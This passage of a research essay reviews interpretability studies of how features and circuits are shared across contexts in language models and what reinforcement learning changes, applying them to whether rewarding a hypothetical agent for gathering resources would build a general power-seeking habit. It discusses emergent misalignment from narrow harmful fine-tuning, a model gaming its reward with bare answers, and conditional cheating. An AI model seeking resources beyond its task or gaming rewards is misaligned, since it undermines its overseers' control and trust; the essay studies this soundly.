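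Training did not replace these rules with a general method. In a model with published copies from different stages of training, the rules accumulated gradually from an early stage. Averaged over the earlier stages, 79% of the rules' contribution came from neurons that survived to the end. The small networks in the previous section instead switched between memorising and generalising. Perhaps the language model's early rules worked well enough to leave little error for a cleaner method to correct.

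This is consistent with the reuse of addition features, because a rule that applies only to results between 150 and 180 can still serve every kind of text in which such a sum appears. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in three Llama models with sums written as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. The overlap between the three formats was greatest among the 50 to 100 most important neurons per layer, and lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format. Removing the shared neurons damaged arithmetic in all three formats, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

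Naganna and colleagues also looked at arithmetic problems that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. Copying the activity of the common neurons from the successful run into the failed one repaired more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. They conclude that the failures come from a shared circuit in the wrong state rather than from different circuits, but this probably claims too much. The two runs had the same correct answer, and a simple classifier can already read the answer from the model's activity in these late layers. Copying the activity may therefore have just copied the answer. The result shows that the model uses a common code for answers across formats, but it is weaker evidence that the model computes them in the same way.

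On average, only 31% of the common neurons followed exactly the same set of rule types in all three formats, although the sets mostly overlapped.

An agent's habit could have the same structure. "Gather resources first" might consist of a hundred small rules, such as "reserve more when fewer than five machines are free", each active in any context where its condition holds. Reward in the cloud job would strengthen some of these rules, which would also affect the agent's behavior in the laboratory. The habit would generalize to the extent that the rules' conditions also occur in the new context, even though no single feature represents it.

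### When a skill does not carry over

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, connected the amount of sharing to how well the skill transfers. They gave 13 models the same additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each format they took the 1% of neurons with the largest effects as the circuit. The table gives median accuracies and average overlaps. When two circuits are the same size, the overlap also determines what share of each circuit's neurons they have in common, which the last column shows.

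| Format | Sums answered correctly | Overlap with the circuit for digits | Share of neurons in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87% | 1 | 100% |
| English words | 36% | 0.145 | 25% |
| Spanish words | 18% | 0.078 | 14% |
| Italian words | 7% | 0.069 | 13% |
| Two random sets | | 0.005 | 1% |

The overlaps were low, but 14 to 29 times higher than chance. Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their digit circuit were also better at sums in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was weaker in Spanish and not statistically significant in Italian.

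The same pattern held for individual sums. When a model barely used its circuit for digits on a sum in words, it almost always got the answer wrong. When it did use the circuit, it was more likely to be right, though it could still fail for other reasons. de Varda and colleagues confirmed this by copying activity into the circuit directly. Sums on which this had a larger effect on the model's preference were more often sums that the model answered correctly. (For predicting mistakes, the model's uncertainty about its next word was as good as this measure in English and better in the other two languages.)

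A model can have a shared circuit and still not use it when the problem looks different. In the study, not using the circuit predicted failure better than using it predicted success, which is a reason to check that a new context activates the circuit before relying on transfer.

The circuits a model uses depend on the task as well as on surface form. When Kisako and colleagues asked five models either to calculate 2 × 1 + 3 or just to spell it out in words, the models used different circuits for the two tasks. They used similar circuits to calculate the same kind of expression in digits and in words. They did not share a circuit between judging which part of an expression to calculate first and the closely comparable task of finding the structure of a sentence.

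These results fit the low overlaps in the table if "similar" is relative. Two formats for one calculation may share only a quarter of their most important neurons and still have more in common than two different jobs. The studies also measured different things, since Kisako and colleagues compared connections between parts of the network and de Varda and colleagues compared neurons. The resource-gathering agent's case depends mainly on whether the model treats reserving machines and mining ore as the same job. The difference in vocabulary should matter less, provided the early layers can translate both into a common form.

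### Facts stored once for each step

Some duplication does not come from differences in subject or wording. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step. For example, given that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, it should complete "Barack's wife was born in" with "1964". The experiment used made-up facts, 20 about each of 2,000 entities.

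The researchers trained the network on every basic fact but only some of the possible combinations, none of which included a chosen 5% of the facts. After 14,000 steps, the network fitted its training data but could answer fewer than a tenth of the new combinations of the other facts. After about 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of them, a delayed improvement that researchers call *grokking*. But even after two million steps, it had not learned to combine the facts in the 5%, although it could recall each of them on its own.

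The lower layers looked up the first fact and passed on the answer, such as "Michelle". The upper layers then looked up the second fact. A standard transformer processes its input through the layers once, in order, and each layer has its own weights. By the time the network has found "Michelle", the lower layers have finished, so the upper layers must hold a second copy of her date of birth. Training creates that copy only for facts that appear as the second step of some combination. The network had learned the general procedure for combining facts, but its upper layers had no copy of the other facts.

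Letting the network use the same weights more than once removes this obstacle. In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, Niu (2026) repeated the experiment with a looped transformer, which runs the same three layers four times, and with networks that can read from a shared memory at several points. Both began to combine facts that had not appeared in the trained combinations, while an ordinary transformer of the same effective depth did not. Niu set a low threshold for success, any accuracy above 10% (chance was about 0.4%), but the difference was clear. A network that runs four layers three times also passed, so full sharing isn't necessary.

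Niu then edited a single fact in each trained network and checked whether the two-step answers that depend on it changed accordingly. In the networks with a common memory, 71–96% of these answers did, depending on the training run, compared with only 4–30% in the looped network without a memory and at most 3% in the ordinary transformer. So sharing weights was enough for the network to reuse its knowledge, but editing a fact through one use often didn't change it in another. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) likewise reports that a weight-sharing transformer with a general circuit for combining facts may not apply it to new facts as expected.

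These percentages come from edits and don't carry over to reinforcement learning, where a policy-gradient update changes every active weight. But the duplication could still matter for a habit. An agent might have one copy of "this is worth stockpiling" in its lower layers, for things it recognises at once, and another in its upper layers, for things it identifies only after some internal reasoning. Rewarding the agent in obvious cases would strengthen the first copy and could leave the second unchanged.

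Models that reason in writing can partly avoid this problem. Once a model has written "Michelle", the name is part of its input, and the lower layers can look up the second fact. Modern agents often write long plans before they act, so a habit stored only in the lower layers could still influence a decision that takes several steps to reach.

### Frequency, variety and size

The dominance of English in many models' training text doesn't explain very well why languages share circuits. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes models trained on different mixtures of languages, which formed shared representations even when no language dominated. How often a language appears in training may have more effect on the output, where English is the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It could also help explain why circuits for Spanish and Italian sums overlap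 less with those for digits, but de Varda and colleagues did not compare how often the models had seen each format.

Variety had a clearer effect in the experiment with combined facts, but the effect depended on the kind of variety. Wang and colleagues varied the number of training combinations per basic fact. With more combinations per fact, the network could handle new combinations of familiar facts sooner. At 18 per fact, it answered 96.7% of the new combinations correctly before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities and facts while keeping the ratio fixed did not have this effect.

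Their explanation resembles the earlier argument about weight decay. A network that memorises 18 combinations for each fact has to store 19 items per fact, including the fact itself. The general circuit needs at most two, one for each step. Its advantage grows with the number of combinations per fact, but not with the number of facts. This suggests that training the resource-gathering agent on ten kinds of resource that each appear in many jobs might encourage sharing more than training it on a thousand kinds that each appear in one. Such training wouldn't help with a resource the agent has only met in isolation, because the network couldn't combine the facts that Wang and colleagues had kept out of all combinations, whatever the ratio of combinations to facts.

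The evidence on model size seems to contradict the earlier argument that spare room favours separate circuits. Lindsey and colleagues found more sharing between languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, particularly between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet. The two models may have differed in more than size, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. Still, it suggests that large models don't use their spare room mainly to keep separate copies. They may use it to build abstract features that a smaller model doesn't have room for and that make sharing possible.

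### What a feature for resources or power would have to do

None of these experiments concerns resources, wealth or power, so they can't show whether a language model has a general feature for any of these that also affects its choices, though they suggest how to test for one.

A researcher could give a model decisions about cash, computers and ore, and find the components that push it towards acquiring more of each. As a control, the researcher could use prompts that mention the same resources but involve a different task, such as copying out a bank balance. If the circuits for acquiring resources overlapped with one another but not with the circuit for copying, the shared components would probably represent more than the vocabulary of money and supplies.

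The next step would be to swap activity between contexts. For example, the researcher could record the model's activity when cash is scarce in the trading game and copy the relevant part into the cloud job, where machines are plentiful. The researcher would then need to measure separately how the model answers a question about how many machines are free and whether it decides to reserve more.

| Design | Answer about free machines | Decision to reserve more |
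|---|---|---|
| One shared feature | Shifts towards "few" | Becomes more likely |
| Separate local circuits | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Shared concept, local triggers | Shifts towards "few" | Becomes more likely only if the cloud job's trigger is open |

A positive result in the cloud job alone wouldn't distinguish the first design from the third, because an agent rewarded for reserving machines would have an active trigger there. The researcher would also need to repeat the swap in a context where reward had never favoured gathering. In either context, if the decision changes only when the copied activity is several times stronger than normal, as with the synonym features, the feature can influence the choice but may have little effect in ordinary use.

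Even a clear effect could come from the model's earlier training on text, which contains many descriptions of people who save, hoard and compete for influence. Running the same test before and after reinforcement learning would show whether reward created the link between the concept and the decision or strengthened an existing one.

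## What reinforcement learning changes inside language models

Several research groups have compared language models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in mathematics, code, logic or science. Their results therefore bear only indirectly on habits like gathering resources. In most of these comparisons, the trained model kept most of its old features and used a few of them more. Some of those features also affected tasks that had not been rewarded, which is hard to explain if reward builds only separate local circuits. However, much of what carried over was ordinary, such as presenting the answer in the right format.

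### How much of the model changes

Comparing two models feature by feature requires a common list of features. If researchers train a sparse autoencoder on each model separately, feature 500 in one list has nothing to do with feature 500 in the other. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used a *crosscoder*, which reads the activity of several models on the same text and describes it with one list. Each feature has a single level of activity but a separate output vector for each model. If $d_{\text{base}}$ is the vector in the original model and $d_{\text{tuned}}$ the vector in the trained one, the feature's score is

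$$\frac{\lVert d_{\text{tuned}}\rVert}{\lVert d_{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_{\text{tuned}}\rVert}$$

A score of 0.5 means both models have the feature equally, and a score near 1 means only the trained model has it.

Shi and colleagues trained two versions each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One version learned by GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with a reward only for the right final answer. The other learned by *supervised fine-tuning*, imitating worked solutions from a larger model. In both versions, most features scored close to 0.5. But after supervised fine-tuning, many features scored above 0.8, and others were present only in the original model. There were very few of either kind after reinforcement learning. The researchers found the same contrast when they repeated the experiment with a Llama model.

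Reinforcement learning therefore seems to work mostly with existing features. But the score doesn't measure how the model uses them. If an agent already had a resource feature and then learned to gather whenever the feature was active, its score would still be 0.5, because only the feature's readout would have changed.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked features throughout training. They trained a single autoencoder on activity from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its later checkpoints, so that each feature kept the same meaning across checkpoints. During 600 steps of GRPO on mathematics, only about ten of the 12,288 features changed substantially. The largest change in layer 27, close to the output, was more than four times the largest in layer 6. However, the autoencoder left just over half of the variation in the model's activity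 unexplained, so it could have missed other changes.

The evidence for preservation at the level of attention heads is weaker than it first looks. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions by supervised fine-tuning, then trained the result further by reinforcement. For each model, they searched for a set of heads sufficient to reproduce its answers. The original model's set had 297 of the 576 heads. The supervised model's set contained 52% of those heads, and the reinforced model's set contained 68%.

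But these sets are so large that random sets of the same sizes would contain 46% and 51% of the original heads. Repeating the search on an unchanged model would probably also give a somewhat different set, so without that comparison it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from training. The reinforced model started from the supervised one, so if the figures are right, reinforcement restored some of the heads that supervised training had displaced.

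### What the strengthened features do

To find out why training on mathematics helped with other subjects, Shi and colleagues collected questions that the original model got wrong and the reinforced model got right. They looked for features that were more active in the reinforced model at the last token of the input. They kept the features that stood out on all five tests of general knowledge and science, which left 50 for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

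They then deleted these features from the reinforced models and set them to a high fixed value in the original models. The table gives the results as percentages of the chosen questions, with Qwen3-4B first and Qwen2.5-7B second. The last column, which is not from the study, shows how many of its wrong answers a model would correct by guessing.

| Test | Right answers lost by deleting the features | Wrong answers corrected by amplifying them | Corrected by guessing |
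|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 46.2, 21.9 | 36.3, 12.5 | 25 |
| CommonsenseQA | 43.9, 24.4 | 36.0, 24.4 | 20 |
| HeadQA | 21.2, 23.8 | 21.2, 14.3 | 20–25 |
| SciQ | 14.0, 44.4 | 38.0, 55.6 | 25 |
| ARC-Challenge | 33.3, 20.0 | 33.3, 40.0 | 25 |
| LogiQA | 24.5, 24.0 | 23.3, 24.0 | 25 |
| PIQA | 17.6, 11.8 | 28.2, 32.9 | 50 |

The last two tests are the best check of whether the features are general, because those tests were not used to choose them. Shi and colleagues conclude that a compact set of features controls generalisation across tasks.

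This conclusion is less secure because the questions were all ones that the reinforced model had answered correctly and the original model had answered wrongly. Any interference could therefore only lower the reinforced model's score and raise the original model's. Amplification did better than guessing on some tests, but not on LogiQA or PIQA. Shi and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to disturb the same number of randomly chosen features.

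It is also unclear what the features represent. Qwen3-4B scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA before training, no better than guessing, and 50.5% after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before and 76.1% after. Mathematics problems are unlikely to teach common sense, so the smaller model probably already knew many of the answers and learned to select the right option.

Du and colleagues have clearer evidence that format matters. In their model, the strengthened features responded to arithmetic signs, the marks around formulas and the breaks between steps, while features for the objects in a problem and their units weakened. To separate reasoning from presentation, they graded every answer twice. The strict grade required the right number inside the marker needed to earn the reward, and the lenient grade required only the right number.

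| Model | Strict grade | Lenient grade | Used the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with the strengthened features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Adding the features' directions to the original model reproduced the main effect of training, but adding random directions did not. Most of the improvement was in presentation, but training for another 2,000 steps also raised the lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8%, so reward improved the reasoning somewhat.

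The habit of formatting answers carried over to new problems. When Du and colleagues rewarded a model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, its strict score on the harder MATH-500 problems rose by 13 points and its lenient score by only 3. The speed argument predicts something like this, because every rewarded answer has a correct format, while the reasoning varies. A habit of preparing early could spread the same way.

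Another of their runs produced a habit that appeared only on the training problems. There, the model's answers shrank from 205 tokens to 9, because it had learned that a bare answer still earned the reward. On new problems, it still wrote solutions of normal length. Perhaps it had memorised the training answers, in which case recognising a problem triggered the habit. Reward can evidently produce both general habits and habits limited to the training problems, even in models of the same family.

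### Active in many tasks, influential in fewer

A feature can be equally active in two contexts but affect behaviour in only one, so a researcher who measured only activity would miss the difference. Suppose part of the agent's network adds the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, to its activity in both the trading game and the cloud job. If the trading game's readout is (0.6, 0.8), this adds 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 to the score for gathering. If the cloud job's readout is (0.8, −0.6), it adds 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0.

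Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, measured activity and influence separately. They multiplied the output of each component $k$, a whole attention or feed-forward block, by a gate $g_k$ that equals 1 in the normal network. For each family of tasks $m$, let $\ell_m$ be the average log-probability that the model assigns to a correct answer. The *control coefficient* is

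$$C_{m,k} = \frac{1}{\ell_m}\,\frac{\partial \ell_m}{\partial g_k}\bigg|_{g=1}$$

The coefficient is the proportional change in $\ell_m$ for a small proportional change in the component's output. If strengthening a component by 1% raises $\ell_m$ from −2 to −1.99, the derivative is 0.01/0.01 = 1, and dividing by −2 gives a coefficient of −0.5. Log-probabilities are negative, so a component that helps has a negative coefficient. Tan and colleagues measured activity as the average length of the component's output.

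Each family then has a row of coefficients, one for each component. To measure how much the families share control, Tan and colleagues stacked the rows into a matrix $C$ and calculated

$$B = \frac{\lambda_{\max}(CC^{\top})}{\operatorname{tr}(CC^{\top})}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue and $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of all of them. $B$ is the fraction of the rows' total squared length that lies along the best common direction. With three families, it ranges from 33%, when the rows are equally long and at right angles, to 100%, when they all lie along one line. They calculated the same measure for activity.

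In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained with GRPO on a mixture of mathematics, code and logic. Activity sharing was about 99.6%, which isn't surprising, since every block is active on every task and the length of a block's output doesn't reflect what it contributes. Control sharing was 83.4% before training and 81.1% after, with standard errors of about 4 points, compared with 43% for random matrices of the same shape. The task families therefore seem to share control, but most of that sharing was there before any reward.

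$B$ can also be high without any sharing. If the three rows were (10, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), no two families would depend on the same component, yet $B$ would be 98% because one row is much longer than the others. Tan and colleagues tested for this. In one comparison, the trained model scored 82.8%, but perpendicular rows of the same lengths would have scored 77.3%. A version of the measure that ignores length gave 58.2%. If all three pairs of families were equally aligned, the cosine between their rows would be about 0.37, so the overlap is real but moderate.

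Tan and colleagues also trained with a penalty for shared control. This lowered $B$ from 81.1% to 68.9% and raised average first-attempt accuracy from 40.4% to 41.7%. The gain is small, but it suggests that a model can do well in all three domains with less shared control, as one would expect from the earlier argument about spare capacity.

The arithmetic features that Du and colleagues studied were sometimes active while having little effect on the model's performance. Deleting a small set of these features lowered the lenient score on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while deleting a set of format features hardly changed it. The arithmetic features were also active when the model worked through logic puzzles, but deleting them there made almost no difference. Someone who measured only their activity would have taken them for general reasoning features.

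When Du and colleagues forced the arithmetic features to a high level in the original model, accuracy rose by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. The features stayed active throughout a long answer in the reinforced model but faded in the original. An agent's habit of gathering resources might similarly depend on keeping a goal active through a long plan. If so, a researcher who only briefly boosted the agent's resource feature would underestimate the habit.

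Other measurements of activity can't distinguish the three designs. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four pairs of models, each with about 7 billion weights, on mathematics problems and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the output. In the three pairs where the model had learned from its own sampled answers, contributions generally became stronger, more varied and less concentrated in a few connections. In the fourth, where the model had learned from pairs of better and worse answers, contributions didn't become consistently stronger or more varied.

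Tan and colleagues repeated these measurements and confirmed that contributions were stronger and less concentrated. The measure of variety was unreliable, since it stayed high in one of their models and almost collapsed in another of similar ability. Stronger connections are compatible with one shared feature, many local circuits or a mixture.

### Concepts the model had before any reward

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already does sometimes, so the result depends heavily on earlier training. Du and colleagues examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had answered wrongly before reinforcement and correctly afterwards. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the original model, it solved every problem at least once and was right in 23.5% of samples on average, so reinforcement had made existing successes more frequent.

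Putting a few worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect without any training. On GSM8K, the examples raised the original model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that the reinforced model reached without examples. On MATH-500, they raised accuracy from 36.0% to only 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after reinforcement, so reinforcement had a larger advantage over examples on the harder problems.

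Earlier training also affects the competition between shared and local paths. In the version with two weights per path, a language model may already have the feature, so reward needs to build only the readout. The table shows how much of the final score comes from the shared path and would therefore carry over to a new context. An existing feature starts at a strength of 1, with a readout of 0. If the feature is missing, both weights start at 0.1, so the path starts at a strength of 0.01, as before.

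| Concepts the model has before reward | 1 context rewarded | 3 contexts | 10 contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Only the general one, such as "resource" | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Only the local ones, such as "cash" and "ore" | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Both general and local | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

If the model has only the general concept, reward in a single context creates an almost entirely general habit. Turner's missing premise would then hardly matter, because the reward would strengthen the general feature without help from other tasks. If the model has only the local concepts, more than a fifth of the habit remains local even after reward in ten contexts.

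A large language model probably has both general and context-specific concepts, since people write about resources in general as well as about cash and ore. When both kinds exist and there are three contexts, the shared path supplies 0.79 of the score, compared with 0.95 when neither exists. Its lead is smaller because all the detectors are already formed, so its readout no longer benefits from a feature that improves faster than the local ones. Pretraining therefore means that a general habit can form from very little reward, but it also gives local habits a better chance than they would have in a network trained from scratch.

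### Narrow and general solutions

The most direct comparison of a general habit with a local one comes from supervised fine-tuning. Researchers have found that training a language model on harmful answers in one narrow domain can make it behave badly in unrelated domains, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, asked why a model would learn the general behaviour when the examples call only for the narrow one. (This is Edward Turner, not the Alex Turner who made the argument about power.)

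The researchers also got a model to learn just the narrow behaviour by penalising changes to its output distribution during training. Their forum summary, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, reports that the general solution fitted the training examples better, even after accounting for the size of the weight change. It was also more stable, in that disturbing the weights harmed its performance less. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution, the model went back to the general one.

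A model with two weights shows one way this could happen. Suppose the score for a harmful answer is $b + d$ in the training domain and $b$ everywhere else, where $b$ is a general tendency and $d$ a local one. Training has to raise the score in the domain from 0 to 1. As in the earlier example with a single context, both weights reach 0.5, so the model has half the tendency in domains where it never trained. A penalty on changes elsewhere would hold $b$ at 0, and $d$ would have to reach 1. The total weight change has a length of 0.71 without the penalty and 1 with it, so the general solution reaches the same score in the training domain with a smaller change. If training continues without the penalty and keeps pushing the score up, $b$ grows again.

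A commenter on the same post suggested a related reason. The narrow solution is a conditional policy, so the model has to learn which inputs should trigger which behaviour, while the general solution is a change of personality and needs no trigger. The commenter added that the distinction isn't sharp, because some personalities are themselves conditional, such as a habit of cheating only on hard problems.

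This supports the idea that training can attach to an existing general concept even when the examples cover only one context. But there are two reasons to be careful about applying it to reward for gathering resources. First, supervised fine-tuning supplies harmful answers that a model learning from reward might never have tried, and in experiments by Shi and colleagues the two methods changed the model's features quite differently.

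Second, the result depends on the model having a coherent general concept of bad behaviour, and the forum summary does not settle how that concept forms in pretraining or why it becomes easier to learn. Stories and arguments often attribute many kinds of wickedness to one sort of character. Saving cash, reserving machines and mining ore may not be linked as closely. If they aren't, the model may have no general tendency covering all three that rewarding one of them could strengthen as easily.

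### How far the results reach

The reinforcement learning experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, mostly from the Qwen family, and most of the studies are preprints. The experiments mainly rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, where a correct answer ends the task, so a model gains nothing by acquiring more than it needs or keeping anything for later. None of them rewarded a habit like gathering resources.

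The choice of feature-finding tool also affects which features appear to change. Du and colleagues trained five kinds of autoencoder on the same activity and compared the directions of the features that training had strengthened most. Among the types that allow few features to be active at once, the best-matching directions had an average cosine of about 0.30, well above the 0.05 expected by chance but far from agreement. Matches between those types and the ones that allow thousands of active features were close to chance. With all five types, format features appeared to grow and content features to shrink, so this broad result is more reliable than any claim about a particular feature.

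The main weakness of this evidence as a test of Turner's argument is that most of these models were trained with rewards from only one domain. Such experiments can test whether what a model learns from mathematics carries over to science questions, but not whether rewards from many different tasks strengthen the same circuits. Tan and colleagues trained on three domains together, but they measured whole blocks of the network, and each block is large enough to contain both a shared feature and separate local circuits.
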